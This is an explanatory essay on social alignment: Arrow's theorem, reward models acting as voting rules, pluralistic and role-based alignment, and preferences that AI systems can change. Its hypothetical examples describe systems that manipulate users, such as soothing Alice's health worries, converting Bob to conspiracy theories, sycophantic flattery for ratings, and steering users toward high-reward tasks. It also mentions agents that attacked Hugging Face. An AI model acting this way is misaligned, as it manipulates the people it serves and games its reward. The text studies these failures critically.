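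An externality is an effect on people who did not agree to it and receive no compensation for it. Korinek and Balwit's examples include surveillance, manipulation of consumers, and lower wages for workers whom a system replaces. Externalities can also be beneficial. A tool for scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than to its developer.

Social alignment requires a system to strike the balance of benefit and harm that society would choose, which can include some harm. Suppose Mark's feed earns him 10 units of value per user and does 4 units of harm to other people through polarization. The net benefit is 6, so society might accept it. If the harm is 15, the net loss is 5, but Mark still earns 10 and has no reason to stop. A tax equal to the harm would leave him with a gain of 6 in the first case and a loss of 5 in the second, so his incentive would match society's.

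Korinek and Balwit favor taxes where a ban would be excessive. Setting such a tax would require measuring the harm, and a poor measure would be another flawed proxy. They suggest requiring impact assessments for some AI projects, like the environmental assessments governments carry out before building a highway.

AI systems can conflict even when each one perfectly serves the person or organization it acts for. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents negotiating the delivery of medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a humanitarian organization, two national governments and a logistics company. All four want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organization wants to distribute it by need, each government wants priority for its own citizens, and the company wants to keep costs down. If there is only one planeload,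 knowing more about what each of them wants will not settle where it should go.

Someone also has to decide whose preferences count. Nay cites the researcher Seth Baum, who divides the problem into standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). The developer of a résumé screener could consult only employers, add applicants, or also include people who never apply because they expect unfair treatment. This choice comes before training and could change the resulting system.

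Nay considers whether a system could owe its fiduciary duty to everyone. He rejects the idea partly because some people would instruct the system to harm others. People also have preferences about how others should behave, and these preferences are often inconsistent and change over time. A lawyer who owed equal loyalty to both sides of a lawsuit would face a similar difficulty.

### If society were a single principal

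Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal case in which social alignment would be the same as direct alignment. They assume that society has complete and well-defined preferences over every choice the system may face, and that society creates, operates and fully controls the system. Society would then be the operator, with a single U(s, a). Polarization would automatically count against Mark's feed, because the people who suffered from it would be among those the feed served.

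Developers would still have to capture society's preferences in training, so every difficulty of the one-person case would remain. But they would not also have to reconcile the operator's interests with everyone else's.

A perfectly altruistic operator who adopted society's preferences could achieve the same result. But Korinek and Balwit warn that he would in effect become a dictator if he misjudged those preferences or if they changed. They see this as a serious risk where no democratic process can correct him.

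In practice, private companies run many of these systems. Even if society ran them, it would often have no complete set of preferences to give them. Suppose three housemates share a robot that has time for one job each evening.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cooking | Cleaning | Laundry |
| Ben | Cleaning | Laundry | Cooking |
| Cleo | Laundry | Cooking | Cleaning |

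Among three housemates, Ana and Cleo would rather the robot cook than clean, Ana and Ben would rather it clean than do laundry, and Ben and Cleo would rather it do laundry than cook. Each housemate has a clear ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever job the robot does, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. Korinek and Balwit trace this observation to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

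In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. When two or more people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
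- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two options.
- There is no dictator, whose own preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails the consistency requirement in the housemates' case. Always following Ana would meet every condition except the last. The theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't rule out a rule that also considers how strongly people feel, provided someone can measure and compare those feelings.

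### What people can still agree on

Korinek and Balwit reply that social alignment can be meaningful even if society has no complete ranking of the options. All three housemates would rather have the robot cook, clean or do the laundry than vacuum at 3 a.m. They therefore share a partial ordering, a ranking that covers some pairs of options and leaves others open. Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially aligned if its choices never contradict the shared ordering. By this definition, the robot is aligned if it does any of the three jobs, but not if it vacuums at 3 a.m.

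Rights often work this way, since they protect certain entitlements and leave people free to disagree about much else. Larger groups tend to agree on less, but Korinek and Balwit expect nearly everyone to support basic measures against human extinction.

They also suggest accepting near-universal agreement instead of unanimity, because a few dissenters could otherwise block almost anything. But if two-thirds support were enough, the housemates' cycle would return. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in such a cycle, so requiring more than two-thirds support rules it out. With m options, the requirement has to be more than (m − 1)/m to rule out every cycle. For 100 options that is over 99%, and a chatbot can choose among vastly more answers. Cycles may be uncommon in practice, but a lower requirement cannot guarantee that they won't occur.

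A partial ordering also gives no guidance on the questions that divide people most. Sometimes people agree to leave a choice to the operator, as when a company decides how to design a product. Korinek and Balwit concede that on other questions, any choice will be contentious until some political process settles the question.

### Other people's preferences in one user's assistant

Even when an assistant serves one user, developers usually train it on comparisons from many annotators, the people who judge its outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When annotators actually want different things, a reward model works as a voting rule.

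Suppose a travel assistant can either book a flight at once (A) or check with the user first (B). Suppose also that 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit of value, 40% prefer B by 5 units, and every annotator picks the option she prefers.

| Option | People out of 100 who prefer it | Strength of preference | Total strength | Average regret if chosen for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: book at once | 60 | 1 | 60 | 2.0 |
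| B: check first | 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.6 |

A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, although B has the higher total value. Either option fails some users. To a user who prefers B, getting A looks like an ordinary human-AI mismatch, but it happens because her assistant learned mostly from people who don't share her preferences.

Collecting more comparisons of this kind would not help. If the minority preferred B by only 1 unit, annotators would make the same choices, but A would then have the higher total, by 60 to 40.

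Random mistakes can carry some information about strength of preference, because people make more of them when they care less. Under the model of noisy rationality described earlier, with β at 1 per unit, the majority would choose A about 73% of the time and the minority would almost never choose it. B would then win about 56% of all comparisons. But if the strengths were 5 and 10, hardly anyone would make a mistake, and A would again win about 60% despite its lower total. Halpern and colleagues report that comparisons cannot reliably identify the option with the highest total unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the difference in value.

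Training can also make an assistant almost always choose what only a modest majority prefers. If the assistant initially chooses A and B equally often and the reward is learned from the 60–40 split, the standard formula for the optimized model makes the ratio of A to B equal to 1.5ᵏ, where k is the strength of optimization. The assistant then chooses A 60% of the time at k = 1 and 98% of the time at k = 10. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse. Many developers also replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before training, which makes a 60–40 split look the same as a unanimous vote.

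### The voting rule inside a reward model

When there are more than two responses, a standard reward model approximates a voting method called the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Training adjusts the reward model's score for each response until the response's predicted average win rate matches the actual one. A higher reward score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the final scores rank responses by how often they win. This ranking is identical to the Borda ranking if the reward model can give every response its own score and is trained on the true share of people who prefer each option in every pair.

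The mathematics is much older than language models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) restates it for training on human feedback, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not given to the reward model. In the travel example, the hidden context is whether an annotator belongs to the 60% or the 40%. The paper proposes learning a range of scores for each response instead of one, so that a developer can see where people disagree. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), researchers originally designed this kind of training for feedback from one person, but developers nearly always apply it to feedback from many.

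The Borda count tends to favor responses that most people find acceptable, which can be a sensible compromise. Critics object that it ranks bland answers above distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Its ranking can also change for reasons unrelated to what people want. Suppose the annotators in the travel example also see B′, a reworded version of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A beats each version 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats B′, so it wins 70% on average and now ranks above A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

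Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this is a practical concern. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. The remedy works only as well as the developer's measure of similarity.

A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose a model scores answers only by their length. Everyone prefers a 300-word answer to one of 100 words and one of 120, but everyone also prefers the 100-word answer to the 120-word one. To fit the preference for the longest answer, the model has to reward length, so it ranks 120 words above 100. Real reward models use far more than length, but according to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the same failure can occur in models that add up several fixed features, and later work extended the result to more complex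 models. These proofs don't show how common the failure is.

### Combining preferences better

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's preferences. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain it, suppose that every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms for choosing under uncertainty, and that the people hold the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its value for any outcome x must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

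U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person she would turn out to be should consider each equally likely.

In the travel example, checking first would have the higher sum, 200 to 60. But that assumes a unit of value means the same thing for everyone. If each member of the majority had more than about 3.3 times the weight of each member of the minority, booking at once would have the higher sum. The theorem gives a developer no way to measure the strengths and no reason why equal weights would be fair.

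Some people also reject the sum of people's values as the objective. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but multiplying the values instead gives the first response a higher score. One comparison per annotator doesn't provide enough information to apply the multiplication rule, because an indifferent population and one split evenly between strong opposing views can produce the same results. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. How long a person takes to decide may also indicate how strongly she feels.

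When developers have only one comparison per person, theory limits what any method can guarantee. Halpern and colleagues report work by Gölz and colleagues on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest total value a system could achieve to the total it does achieve. Each person's value for a response lies between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. When η is large, choosing the Borda winner can lead to a distortion of at least about η, and no method can guarantee less than about η/2. At η = 20, even the best method might deliver only about a tenth of the achievable value in the worst case. The limit gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

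A method called a maximal lottery reaches this limit. It chooses at random, with the probabilities set so that no other plan would beat it in a vote, on average. For the housemates, the robot would do each job with a probability of one-third. Developers can apply the same idea to language models through Nash learning from human feedback, which needs no reward score and trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of competing models. But when one option beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always picks it. In the travel example, a system using the lottery would book at once for everyone, and the minority would gain nothing.

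### Several models instead of one

Developers can also respond to disagreement by representing several points of view instead of looking for a single answer, an approach called pluralistic alignment. For example, they can train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. The system might then present a range of answers, write a statement that most people could accept, or use the reward model closest to what the user says she wants.

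Two reward models would solve the travel example. The assistant would book at once for some users and check first with others, and nobody would have any regret. But this works only because one user's booking does not affect another's. The housemates can't each have a different job done in the same hour. A system that gave every user what she wanted would also serve those who wanted to harm others, and it could reinforce people's existing views, as personalization can.

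The choice of groups matters too, since people of the same age or nationality may still disagree. Halpern and colleagues describe a method some of them developed in 2025 that avoids grouping annotators. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split in the population, so if people divide 60–40 over two responses, the models do too, approximately.

### Negotiated norms

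Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that combined preferences are the wrong goal, however well a developer combines them. In one of their examples, most people say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up their enjoyment would favor such a model but ignore the claims of the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. If most annotators don't notice certain forms of discrimination, counting everyone equally will also produce a model that discriminates. It may be better to give more weight to the people most harmed, partly because they often know more about the harm.

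They are also skeptical of a single system that would serve the preferences of all humanity. Such a system would have to do an intractable calculation, and developers with different interests would have little reason to build it. They propose many systems instead, each following norms that its stakeholders have negotiated for its role. A travel assistant's norms might require it to get the user's approval before spending her money, and a good general assistant might refuse to harm others on her behalf.

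Nay doubts that people could agree on an ethical theory for AI. He writes that agreement would require something like a council whose decisions every affected person would respect, which is "not even remotely practical." This objection applies less to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, because it requires agreement only on the norms for one role at a time. Korinek and Balwit also expect smaller groups to agree more easily.

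But a small group can reach agreement by shifting the burdens onto outsiders, as Mark and his advertisers might. Someone still has to decide who has a stake and what happens if negotiations fail. Settling failed negotiations by a vote can bring back cycles, while continued bargaining will give the most influence to those who can most easily walk away.

### Public law as a record of shared values

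Nay proposes using public law, meaning statutes, regulations and court decisions. Contracts and fiduciary standards would guide what a system does for its principal, while public law would limit what it may do to others. Statutes record what a society has decided to prohibit, and court decisions show how to apply those statutes to particular cases. For example, a law against employment discrimination could give Ted's screener a standard that its biased training data lacked. A ban on using a phone while driving also shows how a society weighs convenience against risk.

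Nay considers legislation better evidence of people's values than polls, because legislators who misread public opinion can lose their jobs. Democracies also have an accepted way to revise laws as values change, which ethical theories lack. Companies already try to avoid legal liability, so he expects them to prefer law-abiding systems to systems built to satisfy a moral theory.

Arrow's theorem also applies to public law, since legislatures vote, and a different order of votes might have produced a different law. Public law still offers a procedure whose results people may accept even when they voted the other way. This is valuable when people disagree, but it means a statute is evidence of what a society decided rather than of a ranking that all its members share.

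Nay acknowledges several limits. Public law mostly prohibits actions, so it may offer little guidance on what good a system should try to do. He discusses only US law and relies on democratic lawmaking, but partisan division could make laws less representative, and interest groups can influence them. AI systems might also find and exploit loopholes.

A system that took the absence of a law as a sign of approval would also be most likely to go wrong with the newest capabilities, because the laws needed to govern them may not exist yet. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When it required a great deal of labor, governments reserved it for a few important targets, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI has greatly reduced the labor required, so such laws are now necessary.

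Korinek and Balwit conclude that society needs new norms, and that some should apply directly to AI systems as well as to the people who run them. This would help when an operator ignores existing norms, or means well but cannot make her system follow them. It can also make violations easier to detect. Checking a lending algorithm for bias, for example, is easier than checking the separate decisions of many loan officers.

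### Is the many-person problem harder?

Nay claims that aligning AI with society is harder than aligning it with one person, which is correct if the aim is a complete ranking of everything a system might do. In Korinek and Balwit's ideal case, where society has complete preferences and full control, it would still face all the difficulties that one person faces. Without that completeness and control, it must also resolve conflicts among its members and influence operators who have other interests. Asking one person a question can often settle a doubt about what that person wants, but no individual has the authority to answer for everyone.

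The claim is weaker if social alignment requires only that a system respect what nearly everyone agrees on, because a widely shared prohibition can be easier to identify than one person's tastes. A developer needs to know very little about anyone's preferences to conclude that a security test should not involve breaking into another company, but needs more specific evidence to learn that one traveler values a refundable ticket at $150. Identifying a prohibition still does not ensure that a trained system will obey it.

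The difficulty also depends on whether people have to share the result. The developer of the travel assistant can let each user decide whether it should check before booking, so she does not have to choose between the 60% and the 40%. The housemates can't each have their own setting, because whichever job the robot does, it does for all three.

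## Is "what a person wants" a clear enough target?

Each of the three housemates knew which job the robot should do. One person's wishes are often less clear, and more evidence doesn't always make them clearer. She may have no preference, or change the one she had. What she says, what she does and what would be good for her may also call for different actions. Nay defines the mismatch by what a human wants but does not say which of these counts.

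### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system could align with. Suppose the traveler tells her assistant, "Book me the cheapest flight to my sister's on Friday." She is going to a birthday dinner that evening. She has an ear infection and knows that flying could make it worse, but she has decided to fly anyway.

| Target | The system does | What the assistant books |
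|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | The $80 flight, which leaves at 10 p.m. and misses the dinner |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | The $120 flight with a long layover, the cheapest that arrives in time |
| Revealed preferences | What her behavior shows she prefers | The direct 6 a.m. flight at $150, because she usually pays more to fly direct and early |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | The direct 9 a.m. flight at $150, because she underrates how tired early flights make her |
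| Interests | What is objectively best for her | A train, to protect her ear |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | It depends on the values |

Gabriel finds a problem with each target on the list. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a fast system may have to act before the person has formed any. Revealed preferences could guide it in those cases, but behavior shows little about rare situations such as emergencies, and people sometimes choose things that harm them. They may also want too little because they have never had the chance to have more. Informed preferences correct mistakes, but a fully informed person can still want to hurt herself or someone else. Acting in her interests rules out most self-harm, but stealing might be in her interest, and that would not entitle her or her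 assistant to steal.

Gabriel favors values because they can combine the other targets. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm others. Under this principle, the assistant could warn the traveler about her ear and then book the flight, since the risk is hers. If she had measles, the principle would count against booking it. But someone still has to choose the principle, and Gabriel acknowledges that it is unclear who has the right to.

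The six targets often call for the same action. If the traveler were healthy and asked for the direct 9 a.m. flight because she wanted to be rested, the same ticket would probably satisfy all of them. When they conflict, a developer's training method favors one whether or not the developer has thought about it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that current methods rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving people what their clicks suggest they want. It also reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

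### The case against matching preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preference matching, the view that a system is aligned with a person when it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible. They doubt that preferences have the form this view requires, so better information about her preferences would not answer their objections.

A person may have no preference for a system to match. In one of their examples, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without considering them equal. If they were equal to her, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or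 one is higher. A system that learned such a function would act on a preference she doesn't have.

There is some evidence that incomplete preferences occur outside philosophy. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study of two experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that incomplete preferences are real.

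The emigrant's choice is hard because freedom and security are different kinds of good, and she may have no common scale for comparing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are willing to use one scale for narrow decisions, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The traveler can say that an hour of flying is as bad for her as losing $50. They doubt that any single scale could also cover her career and friendships.

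Even for a single value, adding up rewards moment by moment can miss what matters. Whether the traveler keeps a promise by meeting a friend at noon depends on what she said last week. A reward based only on the present state can't reflect this unless a designer has included her past promises in that state.

Preferences also depend on context. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows instructions, and an answer that rates well may not be good for the user overall. A developer could write a separate reward for each kind of task, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system maximizing the total across tasks could steer users toward the tasks with higher rewards. Suppose the travel assistant earns 10 points for booking a hotel and 4 for sorting out a visa. It can raise its total by persuading the traveler to ask for hotels. The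 researchers suggest giving a system preferences within each context but none between contexts, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

Finally, people construct their preferences from reasons, and a ranking omits those reasons. Suppose two travelers both choose a 9 a.m. flight over a 6 a.m. one. One wants to sleep, and the other wants breakfast with her daughter. An overnight train with a comfortable bed might suit the first but not the second, and an assistant could not tell them apart from their past choices of flights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates her options under separate concepts, such as comfort or honesty, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides.

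The objections have different consequences for a developer. Incompleteness is an argument against using a single number, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list alternatives that still represent preferences, such as separate scores for separate values or a range instead of a point. The objection about reasons is more fundamental, because it applies to any record that shows only which option someone preferred. They also acknowledge that a useful model has to be compact, and that reward functions are popular partly because they are compact. An approximate number is probably good enough for helping someone choose a flight, but much less so for advising them whether to emigrate.

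### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with the standards appropriate to its role, which for a narrow tool come from its task. For a general-purpose system, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant. This ideal resembles the fiduciary duty Nay recommends but does not depend on court decisions.

A good assistant, in their account, stays aware of how little it knows about a person and doesn't assume that what she prefers in one setting holds in another. When she faces a choice like the emigrant's, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects her values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them. It also respects other people.

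Standards vary between roles that look alike. Li notes that nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A hospital AI system trained on both groups' pooled preferences could blur this difference.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already train systems this way without describing it in those terms. The annotators who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless and truthful. They are rarely the people who will use the answers, and nobody asks them which answer they would enjoy, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard for good answers.

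Such a standard removes the difficulty in the emigrant's case. She has no preference between the two countries for a recommendation to match, but an assistant that explained the consequences and left the decision to her would have done its job. The assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say. In an ordinary task like booking a flight, an assistant with excellent standards can still choose the wrong one because it doesn't know how much the traveler values a refundable ticket.

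Standards also create another source of mismatch, because someone has to apply them. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case, citing recent findings that in a substantial portion of preference training data, the principles conflict or don't favor either answer. When the traveler wants to fly with an ear infection, respect for her choices and concern for her health support different replies. Annotators may disagree about whether the assistant should warn her once or keep trying to change her mind.

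*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and proposes ways to measure it in the datasets developers use. It compares annotators to judges, who also must apply conflicting abstract principles, but argues current methods give annotators too much discretion with too little scrutiny. The traveler may agree with every published principle and still get an assistant that balances them in a way she would reject. Razeghi adds that many of these choices show up only in the answers a model gives in use, so an audit based on other texts can miss them.

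The role-based approach therefore moves much of the mismatch from the person's preferences to the interpretation of a standard. That may be an improvement, because people can read and argue about a written standard but not the numbers inside a reward model. But the traveler would need to know both the standard and how annotators had applied it.

### When preferences change

A person can also want one thing now and the opposite later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it goes against something Alice asked for.

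The case is harder if the assistant caused the change. In a second version of the story, developers train the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She keeps eating badly, stops worrying and ends up truly satisfied. If alignment means matching what Alice ends up wanting, there is no longer a mismatch, even though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

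Carroll and colleagues represent this with a reward function that changes with a person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a) is the value she places on action a in state s when her state of mind is θ. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same action can be bad by the preferences she starts with and good by the ones she ends with.

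In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each showing at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the system acts three times.

| What the system does | Total by Bob's original preferences | Total by his preferences at each moment | Total by his final preferences |
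|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows a conspiracy theory each time | −300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 300 |

Bob's regret from the second policy is 300 by his original preferences, because the system could have left him alone, and zero by his final preferences. If the system scores each moment by the preferences he has at that moment, n showings have a total value of 100(n − 2), so converting him has positive value whenever the system can act more than twice.

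Most people would side with the original Bob. But suppose the system instead plays him difficult jazz, which he dislikes at first and comes to love, and the numbers are the same. Many people would then side with the later Bob. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whose judgment should count.

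Always using the original preferences is not safe either. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him the theories and pull him back if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant gets him writing, but he finds that he dislikes being a poet. The assistant keeps him writing anyway, because it counts only his original preferences.

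Existing training methods also imply a choice about which preferences count, though Carroll and colleagues stress that the parallels are simplified. Recommendation systems trained to maximize engagement over time come closest to counting a person's preferences at each moment. Learning from human feedback usually resembles using the person's final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then earn a better rating by changing the reader's mind with flattery or an authoritative tone, which is one way to understand sycophancy.

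Limiting how far ahead a system plans helps in some cases. If the system counted Bob's preferences at each moment and looked only one step ahead, it would calculate a loss of 100 and leave him alone. But clickbait gets clicks immediately, so a shortsighted system would use it, while one that planned further ahead could learn that users stop trusting its recommendations. Longer planning therefore discourages clickbait but gives the system more to gain from slow persuasion.

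Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count, and each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the system could do very little. The most cautious lets a system act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. The original Bob objects to conspiracy theories, so the system does nothing, but the same rule would also prevent it from ever playing him the jazz.

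These small invented examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. They understate the difficulty in one respect, because Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system already knew all of the person's possible preferences and how they would change. The problem arises even with that knowledge, so more data about Bob would not settle the question. Still, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

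### Setting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from the view that systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. It cites an experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Facebook is not a personal assistant, but the result suggests that an everyday product can change people's attitudes.

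Their system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- Inner coherence limits the conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement requires that she still support what happened when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence caps how far and how fast her preferences move away from where they would have gone under some comparison policy.
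- Epistemic integrity forbids making worse the factual errors that shape her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants.

Bob's case shows why one limit would not be enough. Kanwal and Tran measure reflective endorsement by the person's preferences at the end, so a converted Bob would approve of his conversion. The limit on factual errors would probably stop the conspiracy theories and allow the jazz, as most people would want. It would do less to stop a feed of short videos from gradually making him lose interest in books, because his tastes could change without his forming any false beliefs.

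Bounded influence could catch the videos, but it would not distinguish them from the jazz. At every step, the distance between his actual preferences and those he would have had under the comparison policy counts toward the cap. A lasting change therefore uses up more of the allowance than a passing one, even if it is for the better. The result also depends on the choice of comparison. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They warn that no intervention is an inadequate comparison when someone's preferences are already doing harm, as in addiction.

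Kanwal and Tran leave the size of each limit and most of the measurements to later work, and they haven't tested the framework on a real system. They acknowledge that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. Their framework requires developers to state that decision openly but doesn't give them a way to make it.

### Does alignment have a fixed target?

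Großmann concludes from difficulties like these that alignment is not well defined, because human intentions and values do not provide a single, fixed target. He separates three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what an action will lead to, and coping with a target that changes. He uses the term "performative target shift" for changes that the system causes, as with Bob.

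The right action can also change while everyone's preferences stay the same. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, and the work is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help could become dangerous.

He argues that even a modest-looking target involves contested choices. Researchers trying to remove bias from a language system deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female." Someone had to judge that the first was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

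Großmann is right that "what humans want" does not pick out one target, but this doesn't show that alignment is undefined, only that someone has to choose among the six candidates. Once a developer has chosen, say, the traveler's expressed intentions and fixed them in advance, the assistant will usually either have met them or not, and Großmann accepts that alignment with a specified target is testable in principle. Change doesn't make a target undefined either, since what Alice wanted on Monday is definite even if she wants something else on Friday, though a change is a reason to check again. His argument works best against anyone who claims to have aligned a system with human values once and for all.

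He grants that narrow tasks are an exception, because checking whether an agent kept to a list of approved actions doesn't require a theory of human values. But general assistants rarely stay within narrow tasks. The request for a cheap flight became a question about the traveler's health once she had an ear infection.

For broader tasks, a fair process may substitute for agreement about values. Gabriel argues that people should look for principles that those with different moral beliefs can all endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Großmann considers a later version of this proposal, by Gabriel and Keeling, more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process.

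That objection is correct, but the move can still be progress, because people who disagree about an outcome often accept the same way of settling it. A single person could also use a procedure. Alice might decide in advance that her assistant may lift her fast-food ban only a day after she asks. This would settle the dispute between the earlier and later Alice without deciding which was right, but the rule would not protect her if the assistant had influenced her choice of rule.

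A system can also clearly miss a vague target, just as some people are clearly not tall even though no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. If the traveler asks for a flight to Lisbon and the assistant books one to Lima, it has failed under any reasonable reading of what she wanted. The robot hand that hovered in front of the ball and the agents that attacked Hugging Face failed just as clearly. Developers can therefore establish that a system is misaligned in such cases, even if they could never show that it is aligned in every respect.

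This reply does not help with Alice or Bob, because whether the system failed them depends on which of their preferences count. Someone could at least record what Bob wanted before he began using the system. The record would not settle whether his earlier or later preferences were right, but it would show that they had changed, which his satisfied ratings afterward would not.
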